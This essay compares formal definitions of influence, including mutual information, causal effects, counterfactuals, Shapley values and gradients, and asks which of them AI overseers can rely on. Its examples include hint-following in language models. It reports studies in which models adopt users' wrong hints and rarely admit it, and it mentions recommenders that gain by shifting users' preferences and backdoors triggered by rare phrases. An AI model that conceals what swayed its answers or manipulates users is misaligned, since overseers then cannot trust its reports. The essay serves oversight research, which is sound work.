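# Formal notions of influence and which ones AI oversight should rely on

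## Five definitions of influence

One variable influences another when it makes some difference to it, and much of AI oversight consists of checking for such influence. A tester may want to know whether a sentence in a prompt changed a chatbot's answer, and a regulator may want to know whether a recommender system gains anything by shifting its users' opinions. At least five formal definitions of influence are in use for such questions: mutual information (from communication theory), counterfactual dependence (from philosophy), the average causal effect (from statistics), the Shapley value (from game theory) and the gradient (from calculus). Each is precise, but they can lead to different conclusions about the same system, so a finding that "X influenced Y" means little unless the overseer says which definition it uses.

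Suppose a user asks a language model a medical question and adds, "I think the answer is B," and the model answers B. Whether the hint influenced the answer depends on how influence is defined. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested three commercial models on medical questions with added hints. When the hints pointed to wrong answers, Claude's answer matched the hint in 80% of cases. It switched from its unhinted answer to the hinted one in 77%, and its accuracy fell by 69 percentage points. The match rate includes answers that Claude would have given anyway, while the fall in accuracy misses cases where one wrong answer replaced another. When the hints pointed to the right answer, the match rate was 100%, which by itself is almost no evidence of influence, since the model may have been right without the hint.

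Other papers define influence differently. *CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and counts the hint as influential only if the model switches to the hinted wrong answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) removes the hint and samples four new answers. It counts the hint as influential if the original answer matched the hint and at most one of the new answers does. Under this rule, a hint that only reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway has no influence, whatever part it played in the model's internal processing. An overseer also cannot rely on asking the model. When a user's suggestion had changed the answer, nine of the eleven frontier models the paper tested acknowledged it in only 1% to 31% of cases.

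### A causal model of the hint

Writing down how the system produces its values helps to distinguish these meanings. The standard tool for this is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it by four parts: background variables, which come from outside the model; the variables of interest; a function for each variable of interest, which computes its value from its direct causes and the background variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables.

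For the hint, let X be 1 if the prompt contains it and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the model gives the hinted answer and 0 if it gives any other. U stands for everything else that matters, such as the question, the user's reasons for hinting, and the random numbers with which the model picks its words. Then

$$X = f_X(U), \qquad Y = f_Y(X, U).$$

An invented population of 100 cases illustrates this numerically. In it, users mostly hint at answers the model would have reached anyway, perhaps because those answers are obvious.

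| Kind of case | Cases | Cases where the user hints | Y with the hint | Y without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives the hinted answer regardless | 40 | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| Model gives it only if hinted | 20 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Model never gives it | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Pearl sorts questions about such a system into three levels, nicknamed seeing, doing and imagining. Someone who only sees the logs finds that the model gave the hinted answer in 40 of the 50 cases with a hint and in 10 of the 50 without one. So P(Y=1 | X=1) is 0.8 and P(Y=1 | X=0) is 0.2, where the bar means "among cases in which".

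Intervening on X can give a different result from observing it. Pearl writes do(X=1) for an intervention that sets X to 1 from outside, which replaces the function f_X with the constant 1. The model gives the hinted answer 60 times if a tester puts the hint into all 100 prompts, and 40 times if the tester removes it from all of them. The gap is 0.2, compared with 0.6 in the logs. The rest of the gap in the logs exists only because U affects both the hinting and the answer, which statisticians call confounding. Confounding can even reverse the sign of the apparent effect. In a medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who took a drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. But only 25% would have survived if everyone had been given the drug, and 40% if no one had. The drug helped patients with a natural resistance to the disease and harmed the others, and doctors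 had prescribed it mostly to the resistant patients.

Questions of the third level concern a case that has already happened. This prompt had a hint and this answer matched it; would the answer have been different without the hint? In the table, 40 logged cases fit that description, and in 10 of them the model needed the hint. Hence

$$P(Y_{X=0}=0 \mid X=1, Y=1) = 10/40 = 0.25.$$

Here $Y_{X=0}$ is a potential outcome, the value Y would have taken had X been 0 and the background stayed the same. Bareinboim and colleagues call this quantity the probability of necessity. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes interventional questions, which are typically about the future effects of an action, from counterfactual questions, which are typically about the past.

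The difference matters because experiments on a population don't establish what happened in one case. The trial above gave 60 hinted answers with the hint and 40 without. The totals would have been the same in a population where the hint pulls the model towards the hinted answer in 60 cases and pushes it away in the other 40. All 60 hinted answers given with the hint would then depend on it, compared with a third of them in the original population. Combining the trial with the logs narrows the possibilities, but the share of logged matches that depended on the hint could still be anywhere from 25% to 50%.

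In a starker example, Bareinboim and colleagues construct two models of a treatment that agree on every observation and every experiment, and in both the treatment has no effect on average. In one model, a treated patient who died would certainly have died without treatment, while in the other the same patient would certainly have lived. They also prove that for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one level leaves some questions at the next level open, and answering them requires something from outside the data. According to *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), observational data suffice for the first level, the second requires arrows that stand for real causal relations, and the third requires the deterministic functions.

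### Mutual information and the average causal effect

Two of the five definitions describe populations. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y on average. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, define it by a formula that can be rearranged as

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x} P(x) \sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\,\log_2 \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)},$$

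where the base-2 logarithm puts the result in bits. P(y) is how often Y takes the value y overall, and P(y | x) is how often it does so among the cases in which X is x. The fraction compares the two, and P(x) weights each value of X by how common it is. The sum is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. Swapping X and Y leaves the total unchanged, so the measure has no direction, and a common cause raises it just as a real effect does. In the logs of the example it comes to about 0.28 bits, out of a possible 1. If a tester decides by coin flip which prompts get the hint, it drops to about 0.03.

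The second figure has a causal meaning. Janzing and colleagues argue that when X causes Y, with no common cause or reverse effect, all of the dependence between them comes from X's effect on Y, so mutual information is a sensible measure of causal strength. It still varies with how often X occurs. If the tester put the hint into only 1% of prompts, the figure would be about 0.001 bits, although the hint would be just as effective in the prompts that contained it. Janzing and colleagues therefore distinguish factual influence from potential influence, which they identify with channel capacity, the largest mutual information that any input distribution could produce through the same mechanism.

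The average causal effect ignores how common hints are. It compares two interventions:

$$\mathrm{ACE} = E[Y \mid do(X=1)] - E[Y \mid do(X=0)].$$

E stands for the expected value, i.e. the average over the population, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of yes. The example gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. An equivalent form in potential outcomes is $E[Y_1 - Y_0]$, the average of the difference X makes in each case. The main weakness is that cases in which the hint helps produce an answer can cancel cases in which it prevents the same answer. The measure also misses any change that leaves the mean the same, as Janzing and colleagues point out. For example, a hint that made a numerical estimate much more erratic without moving its average would score zero.

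Both measures require someone to define X and Y. This takes some care for language models, because the raw variables are strings of tokens (words or pieces of words). Park and Zhou (2025) note in *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* that it is trivially true that the prompt has a causal effect on whether the output is about sports. A tester learns something only from narrower events, such as "the prompt contains this sentence" and "the answer is B".

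### Counterfactual dependence

The single-case notion goes back at least to David Hume, who in 1748 described a cause as something without which the effect "never had existed". The philosopher David Lewis turned the idea into a worked-out theory in 1973, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets it out in detail. For two distinct events that both occurred, the later one causally depends on the earlier if it would not have occurred without it. In potential outcomes, with u for the background of the case at hand, the hinted answer depended on the hint when

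$$Y_1(u) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Y_0(u) = 0.$$

Lewis explained "would" in terms of possible worlds. "Without the hint, the model would have answered C" is true if some world with no hint and the answer C is closer to the actual world than any world with no hint and a different answer. He excluded what he called backtracking, such as reasoning that a user who left out the hint would have been less sure of the answer, so the question would probably have been harder, so the model would have done worse. Instead, the hypothetical world keeps the actual past until just before the hint and diverges only then. The do-operator achieves the same thing by cutting X off from its usual causes.

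Lewis took dependence to be enough for causation, but causation does not require it. Suppose two assassins, A and B, aim at a dictator, and B holds fire on seeing A shoot. Without A, B would have fired, so the death does not depend on A's aiming. Lewis therefore counted any chain of dependences as causation. The bullet's flight depends on A's aiming, and the death depends on the bullet's flight because B has stood down by then. This fails if B also fires but A's bullet arrives first. Partly because of such cases, Lewis proposed a new theory in 2000, based on a relation he called influence. One event influences another if a range of small changes to the first would change whether, when or how the second occurs. By that standard, a hint whose exact wording shaped the model's explanation influenced the response even if the model would have chosen answer B regardless. Critics object that this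 theory counts far too many things as causes. For example, a poison may kill more slowly on a full stomach, but few people would call the victim's dinner a cause of death.

Chance is a further complication, and it is usually present in language models. A model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampler then picks one at random. At temperature zero the randomness mostly disappears, and the tester only has to rerun the question without the hint. With sampling switched on, researchers disagree about what the counterfactual is.

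Chatzi, Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, hold that a proper counterfactual changes only the text and keeps the sampler's random numbers the same. They write the sampler as a structural equation that adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. Anyone who has stored the state of the random number generator can then change the prompt and sample again with the same random numbers. They acknowledge that other samplers would produce the same token probabilities but different counterfactuals, so the counterfactual depends partly on how the developer built the sampler. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, rejects this approach. Beckers argues that if the model really is random, what it did on one prompt carries no information about what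 it would have done on another, so one should simply run it on the other prompt.

The two views give different numbers. Suppose a model chooses between two single-token answers, picks B with probability 0.6 given the hint and 0.3 without it, and in this case answered B with the hint. If the same random numbers are replayed without the hint, the model still answers B half the time, so the chance that the hint made the difference is 50%. On Beckers's view it is 70%, the probability that the model would not pick B without the hint. An outside tester of a commercial model can usually do only what Beckers recommends. That method measures something close to a weaker notion that Lewis introduced for chancy events, in which an effect depends on a cause if the effect would have been much less likely without it. The four-sample rule of Zhou and colleagues is in effect a rough test for this kind of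 dependence.

### Shapley values and gradients

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide what a coalition earns among its members. It needs a value function v, which assigns a number v(S) to every set S of contributors: the outcome when only those contributors are present. For n contributors, the share of contributor i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

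where the sum runs over all sets S that leave i out. The bracket is what i adds on joining S, and |S| is the number of members of S. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders of arrival in which exactly the members of S come before i.

If the hint is the only contributor, and v is the probability of the hinted answer under intervention, the formula reduces to the average causal effect, 0.6 − 0.4. If a retrieved passage also points to that answer, the probability might be 0.4 with neither, 0.6 with the hint alone, 0.7 with the passage alone and 0.8 with both. The hint adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.15. The passage's share is 0.25, and the two shares add up to the full rise from 0.4 to 0.8.

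The Shapley value therefore depends on the choice of v, and *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) calls the step from a machine-learning model to a value function non-trivial. That step requires defining the model's output when some inputs are absent. One option is to average the output over the cases in the data that share the remaining inputs. The other is to fix the remaining inputs by intervention and fill in the absent ones at random from the whole population. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with a function that returns its first input and ignores its second, in a population where the two are always equal and each is 1 half the time. When both are 1, averaging over matching cases gives each input a share of 1/4, although the function never uses the second. Under intervention, the shares are 1/2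 and 0. The term "Shapley value" can therefore refer to a measure based on association or one based on causation.

Gradient sensitivity is the partial derivative of the output f with respect to one input at the current point:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{f(x_1,\dots,x_i+\varepsilon,\dots,x_n) - f(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The numerator is the effect of raising $x_i$ by ε while leaving the other inputs alone, and the limit takes ε toward zero. The text of a hint has no gradient because it can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount, but the numbers that represent the hint inside the model can be. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) treats a small movement in a model's activations (its internal numerical state) as the intervention, and the resulting change in the probability of words that express a concept as the effect. A derivative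 at one point doesn't reliably predict the effect of a large change, so a model already certain of its answer may have a gradient near zero even where deleting the hint would overturn that answer.

### What each definition requires

| Definition | What the overseer needs | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Records of X and Y together | Population |
| Average causal effect | The power to set X, or records plus causal assumptions | Population |
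| Counterfactual dependence | The full causal model, including the noise in this case; for a deterministic system, a second run | One case |
| Shapley value | A value for every set of contributors, from data or from interventions | Whatever the value function describes, often one output |
| Gradient sensitivity | The model's weights, so as to compute the derivative | One input, and only its close surroundings |

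Intervening on X is easy when X is part of a prompt, because the tester writes the prompt. It is much harder when X is a user's opinion or a market price, and the overseer then has to rely on records and assumptions.

The five definitions also differ in kind. Mutual information describes association, however it arose. The average causal effect compares what happens under two settings of X across a population, and counterfactual dependence does so in a single case. The gradient makes the same comparison for two nearly identical settings. Unlike the other four, the Shapley value divides up a quantity that another measure has to supply, so it can be no more causal than that quantity.

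Researchers disagree about whether Shapley values and gradients count as causal. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say that most such methods, including all those based on gradients, measure association and become causal only under assumptions that researchers seldom state. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue, in effect, that a program's inputs cause its output, so intervening on them requires no theory of the world outside the computer. Much of the disagreement goes away once one specifies whether Y is the model's output or the real-world outcome it predicts. If a bank's model gives a loan applicant a low score, a gradient can correctly describe the causal effect of the income field on the score, but it is not evidence that a higher income would make the applicant more likely to repay.

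## How the definitions disagree on small examples

When two measures of influence disagree about a language model, the reason may be the definitions or just noisy estimates. For a circuit of two or three bits one can calculate everything exactly, so any disagreement has to come from the definitions. Four circuits are enough to separate the five measures:

- Common cause: Z is a coin flip, and X and Y both copy it.
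- XOR (short for "exclusive or"): X and Z are independent coin flips, and Y is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.
- OR: X and Z are independent coin flips, and Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1.
- Rare signal: Y copies X, which is 1 only once in a thousand times.

Mutual information and the average causal effect describe a circuit as a whole. The last three columns of the table describe the particular case specified in the first column.

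| Circuit and case | I(X;Y), bits | Average causal effect | Would Y change if X flipped? | Shapley value of X | Gradient with respect to x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause, all bits 1 | 1 | 0 | No | 0 | 0 |
| XOR, X=1 and Z=0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0.25 | 1 |
| OR, X=1 and Z=1 | 0.31 | 0.5 | No | 0.125 | 0 |
| Rare signal, X=1 | 0.011 | 1 | Yes | 0.999 | 1 |

In the common-cause circuit, X gives 1 bit of information because it completely reveals a fair coin flip. But Y = Z, so setting X from outside doesn't change Y, and every other measure is zero. The Shapley value is zero only because this version fills in absent inputs by intervention rather than from matching cases.

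In the XOR circuit, Y is 1 half the time whatever X is, so X alone says nothing about Y, and the average causal effect is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Yet flipping X flips Y every time. The average hides this because raising X from 0 to 1 raises Y when Z is 0 and lowers it when Z is 1. For the Shapley value, the expected output is 0.5 with neither input fixed, 0.5 with either one fixed, and 1 with both. X therefore adds nothing if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second:

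$$\phi_X = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.5-0.5) + (1-0.5)\bigr] = 0.25.$$

Z gets the same share.

In the OR circuit, Y is 1 three-quarters of the time, so its uncertainty is 0.81 bits. Learning that X is 1 removes all of it, while learning that X is 0 leaves 1 bit. The average left over is 0.5 bits, so the mutual information is 0.31 bits. The average causal effect is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. When both inputs are 1, flipping either one alone leaves Y at 1. The Shapley calculation starts from an expected output of 0.75, which rises to 1 once either input is fixed at 1, so each input gets half of the 0.25 increase, or 0.125.

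In the rare-signal circuit, X controls Y completely and the average causal effect is 1. The mutual information is

$$0.001\,\log_2\frac{1}{0.001} + 0.999\,\log_2\frac{1}{0.999} \approx 0.011,$$

because Y is nearly always 0 and there is little uncertainty for X to remove. The channel capacity is 1 bit, which the circuit would reach if X were 1 half the time. The Shapley value is 1 minus the population average of 0.001.

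The gradient column needs formulas that are also defined between 0 and 1. The table uses x + z − 2xz for XOR and x + z − xz for OR, whose gradients with respect to x are 1 − 2z and 1 − z. These match the counterfactual column only because both formulas are linear in x. The formula sin²(π(x+z)/2) also computes XOR correctly on bits, but its gradient at X=1, Z=0 is 0 rather than 1. A neural network's outputs between these inputs depend on its training, so an overseer can't assume that its gradients match the counterfactual effects.

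### What records can't show about XOR

XOR has a practical use in encryption. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues give this example in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2021). If X is a text in binary and Z is a random secret key, their XOR, Y, is the encrypted text. Someone without the key will find no statistical relation between X and Y, but it would be odd to conclude that the text contributed nothing to its encrypted version.

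In *How else can we define Information Flow in Neural Circuits?*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover study networks that carry a message M from one place to another. In one example, the first wire carries M XOR Z, where Z is an independent random bit, the second carries Z, and a receiver combines the two to recover M. Neither wire alone has any mutual information with M. The records of the two wires are also symmetrical, so no calculation on the records, however many there are, could reveal that M affects only the first wire. The paper proves a more general result about measures that use only the records. If such a measure always finds an unbroken path from the message to wherever information about it appears, then in some networks it will also mark wires that M does not affect.

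Counterfactual dependence identifies the right wire here. But it still marks the wire carrying M XOR Z when the network discards Z, even though nobody can then recover anything about M from that wire. This is a mistake if the overseer wants to know what an outsider could learn, but not if the overseer wants to trace how the system works.

### Measuring an arrow by cutting it

Janzing and colleagues looked for a single number that would express the strength of an arrow in a causal diagram and would handle cases like XOR. Their 2013 paper starts from five postulates:

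- P0: If an arrow has zero strength, the diagram without it still fits the data. In a diagram that fits, once one knows a variable's direct causes, nothing except its own effects helps to predict it further.
- P1: If the whole system is X → Y, the strength is the mutual information I(X;Y).
- P2: The strength depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on how often each combination of those causes occurs.
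- P3: The strength is at least the mutual information between X and Y given Y's other direct causes.
- P4: If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every arrow in it.

Their own measure treats the arrow as a wire. Cut the wire from X to Y, and feed the loose end with random values that are as common as X's own values but have no connection with the actual X. The strength is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original distribution and the one after the cut. This is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and it is zero only if they are the same. With one other cause Z, it comes to

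$$\mathfrak{C}_{X\to Y} = \sum_{x,y,z} P(x,y,z)\,\log_2 \frac{P(y \mid x,z)}{\sum_{x'} P(y \mid x',z)\,P(x')}.$$

For XOR, the numerator is always 1 because X and Z together determine Y, and the denominator is always 1/2 because a random bit has replaced X. The strength is therefore log₂ 2, or 1 bit. For OR, the strength is 1 bit when Z is 0 and zero when Z is 1, because X then makes no difference, so the average is 0.5 bits. The common-cause circuit has no arrow from X to Y to cut, so its strength is zero. The strength for the rare signal is again 0.011 bits, as P1 requires.

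The postulates rule out most of the alternatives. The average causal effect fails P0 because it is zero for XOR, even though the arrow from X to Y can't be removed, since X still determines Y once Z is known. Mutual information fails on the common-cause example. Measuring the information between X and Y given Z avoids that problem but fails when X is nearly a copy of Z. Knowing Z then leaves almost nothing to learn about Y from X, however strongly X acts on Y.

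Transfer entropy, a common measure for time series, has a similar problem. It measures, in bits, how much X's past improves a prediction of Y's present that already uses Y's past. Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani devised an example in which two series copy each other's last value at every step. Y's value two steps ago then predicts its present value perfectly, so X's past adds nothing and the transfer entropy is zero, although X alone determines Y at each step. Janzing and colleagues concede that this criticism is slightly unfair, since no amount of observation could distinguish such a system from two series that never interact. But the problem remains when copying is imperfect. If 1% of the copies are wrong, the transfer entropy is about 0.06 bits, while the arrow-cutting measure gives 0.92.

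Ay and Polani's own proposal, information flow, replaces the observed probabilities in mutual information with interventional ones:

$$I(X \to Y) = \sum_x P(x) \sum_y P(y \mid do(x))\,\log_2 \frac{P(y \mid do(x))}{\sum_{x'} P(x')\,P(y \mid do(x'))}.$$

This version correctly gives zero for the common cause, but it also gives zero for XOR. A second version, in which the experimenter sets Z as well, gives 1 bit for XOR but fails when X and Z are always equal. If X copies Z, setting Z also fixes X, and the flow drops to zero. If Z copies X, setting Z leaves X free to vary, and the flow is 1 bit. Both cases have the same records and the same mechanism for producing Y, so P2 requires the same answer.

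### Whether the postulates bind an overseer

Janzing and colleagues don't think every reasonable measure must satisfy their postulates, and they say the right measure may depend heavily on its purpose. For oversight, P1 is the most questionable of the five, because it makes the strength depend on how often the cause occurs.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Schamberg, Xie and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the effect of winning the lottery on a person's spending from the effect of the lottery itself. The average causal effect measures the effect of winning, which is large. Mutual information measures the effect of the lottery, which is close to zero because so few people win.

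*Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity* (Gao, Kannan and colleagues, 2016) starts from different axioms because it aims to measure potential influence. It requires that the measure depend only on the mechanism, that processing a signal further never increase its influence, and that the influences of separate channels add up. Channel capacity satisfies all the paper's axioms. Both sets of axioms are plausible, but channel capacity gives 1 bit for the rare-signal circuit, while the measure from the other set gives 0.011 bits. An overseer looking for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that some rare phrase triggers, needs the larger figure.

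P4 is unsuitable for questions about total effects. Schamberg and colleagues consider a contraceptive pill that directly raises the risk of blood clots but also lowers it by preventing pregnancy, which itself causes clots. If the two effects cancel exactly, the pill has no total effect on the risk. P4 requires that if a set of arrows has zero strength, every arrow in it does too. This requirement is reasonable for finding out whether any route of influence exists, but not for deciding whether the pill makes clots more likely.

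The arrow-cutting measure also has trouble with redundancy. Suppose three wires carry copies of the same bit and the output follows the majority. Cutting any one wire changes nothing, so each has zero strength, but the three together have a strength of 1 bit. Backup components in neural networks cause the same problem in practice. Janzing and colleagues suggest cutting many arrows at once to address it.

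Logs are also not always enough to measure influence. Wang and Wang (2017), in *On the Boundary Between Qualitative and Quantitative Measures of Causal Effects*, consider cases in which one cause of Y duplicates the information in another, for instance because X and Z are always equal. The arrow-cutting formula then depends on how Y behaves when X and Z differ, which never happens in the data. Wang and Wang prove that no other measure can handle these cases while meeting four modest conditions. It must be computable from the observed distribution, be zero for causes that add nothing to the prediction of Y, be positive for causes that are indispensable to it, and never jump when the data change slightly. A trace of noise in Z makes X indispensable, and a trace of noise in X makes it superfluous, so without noise X's strength would have to be both positive and zero.

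This result applies to auditors who have only records. Someone who can run the model may be able to test it on input combinations that never occur in use, and so evaluate the formula.

P0 seems the most useful of the five for an overseer who wants to declare that an input has no influence. A measure that violates P0 can be zero even when changing the input always changes the output, as happens with the average causal effect for XOR. An easy precaution is to report the average effect separately for each value of the other inputs, which gives +1 and −1 for XOR.

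### Actual causality and the OR circuit

When both inputs of the OR circuit are 1, neither counts as a cause under the simple counterfactual test. Suppose a hint and a retrieved passage both point to answer B, and either would be enough to make the model choose it. Removing just one of them leaves the answer unchanged, yet something must have produced it. This problem is called overdetermination, and Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causality, meaning the causes of a particular event, is supposed to handle it. They published the definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) changed it again.

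All three versions apply the simple test while holding some other variables fixed. The first two allow these variables to be fixed at values they did not actually have. For example, if we suppose that the passage was absent, the hint makes a difference to the answer, so the hint is a cause. By the same reasoning, the passage is also a cause. A further condition rules out some unwanted causes. It requires that, with X at its actual value, the effect still occurs under the supposition, even if certain other variables return to their actual values.

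The 2015 version is simpler, because it allows the tester to freeze variables only at their actual values. X = x is a cause of an event if three things hold:

1. X = x and the event both happened.
2. For some other value of X, and some set of variables frozen at their actual values, the event would not have happened.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets the second condition (X may stand for several variables at once).

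Under this definition, the hint and the passage together are a cause. Each is "part of a cause" but not a cause by itself. Halpern considers this an advantage because it distinguishes OR from a circuit that needs both inputs, where each input is a cause by itself.

Freezing also handles the kind of case that Lewis's chains of dependence could not. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle still breaks without it, whichever facts we freeze.

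The main drawback is that the answer depends on which variables the causal model includes. Suppose the language model turns to the passage only when it finds no hint. An extra variable can represent whether the language model fell back on the passage, which is 0 in this case. Freezing that variable at 0 makes the hint a cause by itself, and the passage is no longer part of any cause. The inputs and outputs still follow the same OR table, so a tester who only reruns prompts can't tell which description is right. Halpern considers this dependence a feature, since adding a variable for the mechanism signals that one cares about it. An overseer's verdict may therefore depend on knowledge of the language model's internals that nobody has.

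The older versions also find too many causes. If a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2, they count only the 17 supporters as causes of the victory. But if there is also a third candidate who receives no votes, they count the two people who voted against the winner as causes too. Similarly, if a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned, the older versions count the antidote as a cause of the drinker's survival, and the 2015 version still counts it as part of a cause. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already concluded that structural equations alone can't settle such questions, and added a ranking of how normal different situations are. A tester can then ignore hypothetical situations that are less normal than what actually happened. But somebody has to decide what is normal, and it isn't obvious how to do that for a language model.

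The 2015 definition is computationally easier to check than its predecessors, but a brute-force check with 20 other variables would still have to try about a million subsets of those variables. The result is also only a yes or a no, though a related notion, degree of responsibility, turns it into a number. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and thinks one can show at most that a definition is useful.

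### Rewarding agents for influence

The rare-signal circuit matters for a dispute about how to train AI agents to work together. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a bonus for influencing each other. Agent k takes an action, and the training program works out how agent j would have responded to other actions that k might have taken. The bonus for influencing j is

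$$c = D\Bigl(p(a_j \mid a_k, s)\,\Big\|\,\sum_{a'} p(a' \mid s)\,p(a_j \mid a', s)\Bigr),$$

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, s is the situation, and the sum averages j's responses over k's possible actions a′, weighted by how likely k was to take them. Jaques and colleagues describe this as counterfactual reasoning. Since it compares probabilities of actions without holding the random numbers fixed, it really belongs on the second of Pearl's levels, intervention. It can detect an XOR relation as long as s includes the other input.

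Agents with the bonus earned more collectively than agents without it in two games where each agent can gain in the short run by not cooperating. In one game, an agent learned to move only when it was pursuing an apple, so its movements showed the others that there was an apple they couldn't see. In a version with explicit messages, influence was sparse, exceeding its average in fewer than 10% of timesteps.

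The critics object that, on average, the bonus equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions in a given situation. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019), in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, describe an agent that almost always sends the same message to a partner that always repeats what it hears. The sender completely controls the partner, but the mutual information is close to zero, as in the rare-signal circuit. If the rare message has a probability of 0.001, the bonus is about 10 bits when the agent sends it and 0.0014 bits otherwise, for an average of 0.011 bits. A test of 100 messages has about a 90% chance of not including the rare one.

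Bouchacourt and Baroni instead weight all possible messages equally, which raises the figure for the rare signal to 1 bit. They tested this measure on two agents that had to choose the better of two tools for a fruit, where one agent saw the fruit and the other saw the tools. For agents without memory, the measured effect of the fruit agent's messages on its partner was 0.13 with the channel blocked and 5.0 with it open, and the share of correct choices was 85% with the channel blocked and 97% with it open.

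The frequency-weighted measure has remained in use. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) rightly warned that informative messages don't prove that anyone is listening, and it recommended interventions. But according to Bouchacourt and Baroni, its metric, the causal influence of communication, still weights each message by how often the sender uses it. A survey, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), presents a high value of this metric as necessary and sufficient for listening. The rare signal shows that a high value isn't necessary. Another survey, *Emergent Language* (2024), still describes the metric as a form of mutual information. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) again uses influence between agents as a reward.

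The objection is stronger against an audit than against a training bonus, because weighting by frequency can make a fully controlled agent look independent in an audit. In training, the weighting encourages the sender to use both messages equally often, since this would raise the average bonus from 0.011 bits to 1 bit. But it also rewards the sender for being unpredictable, not just for having its messages followed.

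Weighting the symbols equally is also somewhat arbitrary. If nine of ten symbols mean the same thing to the listener and the tenth means something else, equal weighting gives only 0.47 bits. Gao and colleagues criticise this sensitivity to duplicates and prefer channel capacity, which is 1 bit however many synonyms there are. Capacity measures potential influence, so it also suits an overseer who has to plan for worst-case leakage.

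None of these choices helps to distinguish good influence from bad. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might influence another in a non-cooperative way, but they argue that messages are safer than actions in this respect, because the listener learns only from its own reward and can ignore messages that don't help it. Consistent with this, agents that were more open to influence also earned more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other. But their agents met repeatedly, so listeners would have learned to ignore a liar over time, and they note that this may not hold for agents that meet only once.

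## Checking whether an objective rewards influence over a variable

Jaques and colleagues rewarded influence on purpose, but a developer can also reward it by accident. A recommender rewarded for clicks may get more of them by changing what users like than by catering to what they already like. A developer can check for this before training, because the answer depends on the objective and the environment rather than on the system's inner workings. *Agent Incentives* (2021) introduced the usual method, and *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives an extended version.

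The method starts from a causal influence diagram, which is a causal diagram with nodes for one decision (D), one or more utilities (U) that the agent tries to maximise, and the environment. Arrows into the decision show what the agent observes when it decides, and all other arrows show direct causes. The agent's policy is its rule for turning observations into decisions, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility. Adding a policy and a function for each remaining variable turns the diagram into an ordinary structural causal model, so interventions and counterfactuals work as before.

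The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw the diagram for the planned system.
2. Delete the arrow into the decision from any observation that can't help the agent. The result is the "minimal reduction" of the diagram.
3. Look for directed paths, which follow the arrows. A path from a variable to the decision means that the agent may have reason to respond to that variable. A path from the decision through a variable to the utility means that it may gain by influencing that variable.

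### Three incentives

A variable X has value of information if the agent could do better by observing it. With V* for the highest expected utility that any policy can reach, the condition is

$$V^*(X \text{ observed}) > V^*(X \text{ not observed}).$$

This resembles mutual information but counts only information that improves the decision. The graphical test checks whether learning X could still change the estimate of the utility U, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. It traces every path between X and U, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A known variable blocks any path through it, unless both neighbouring arrows on the path point into it. In that case, the variable blocks the path only if it and all its effects are unknown. Step 2 of the procedure applies this test to each observation.

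X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. That means that for some value x and some background u,

$$D_{X=x}(u) \neq D(u).$$

This incentive is counterfactual dependence with the agent's decision as the outcome, where X changes and the policy stays the same. The graphical test is whether the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to D. Whether such an incentive is good depends on the variable. Developers want an agent to respond to a shutdown command, but usually not to an applicant's race.

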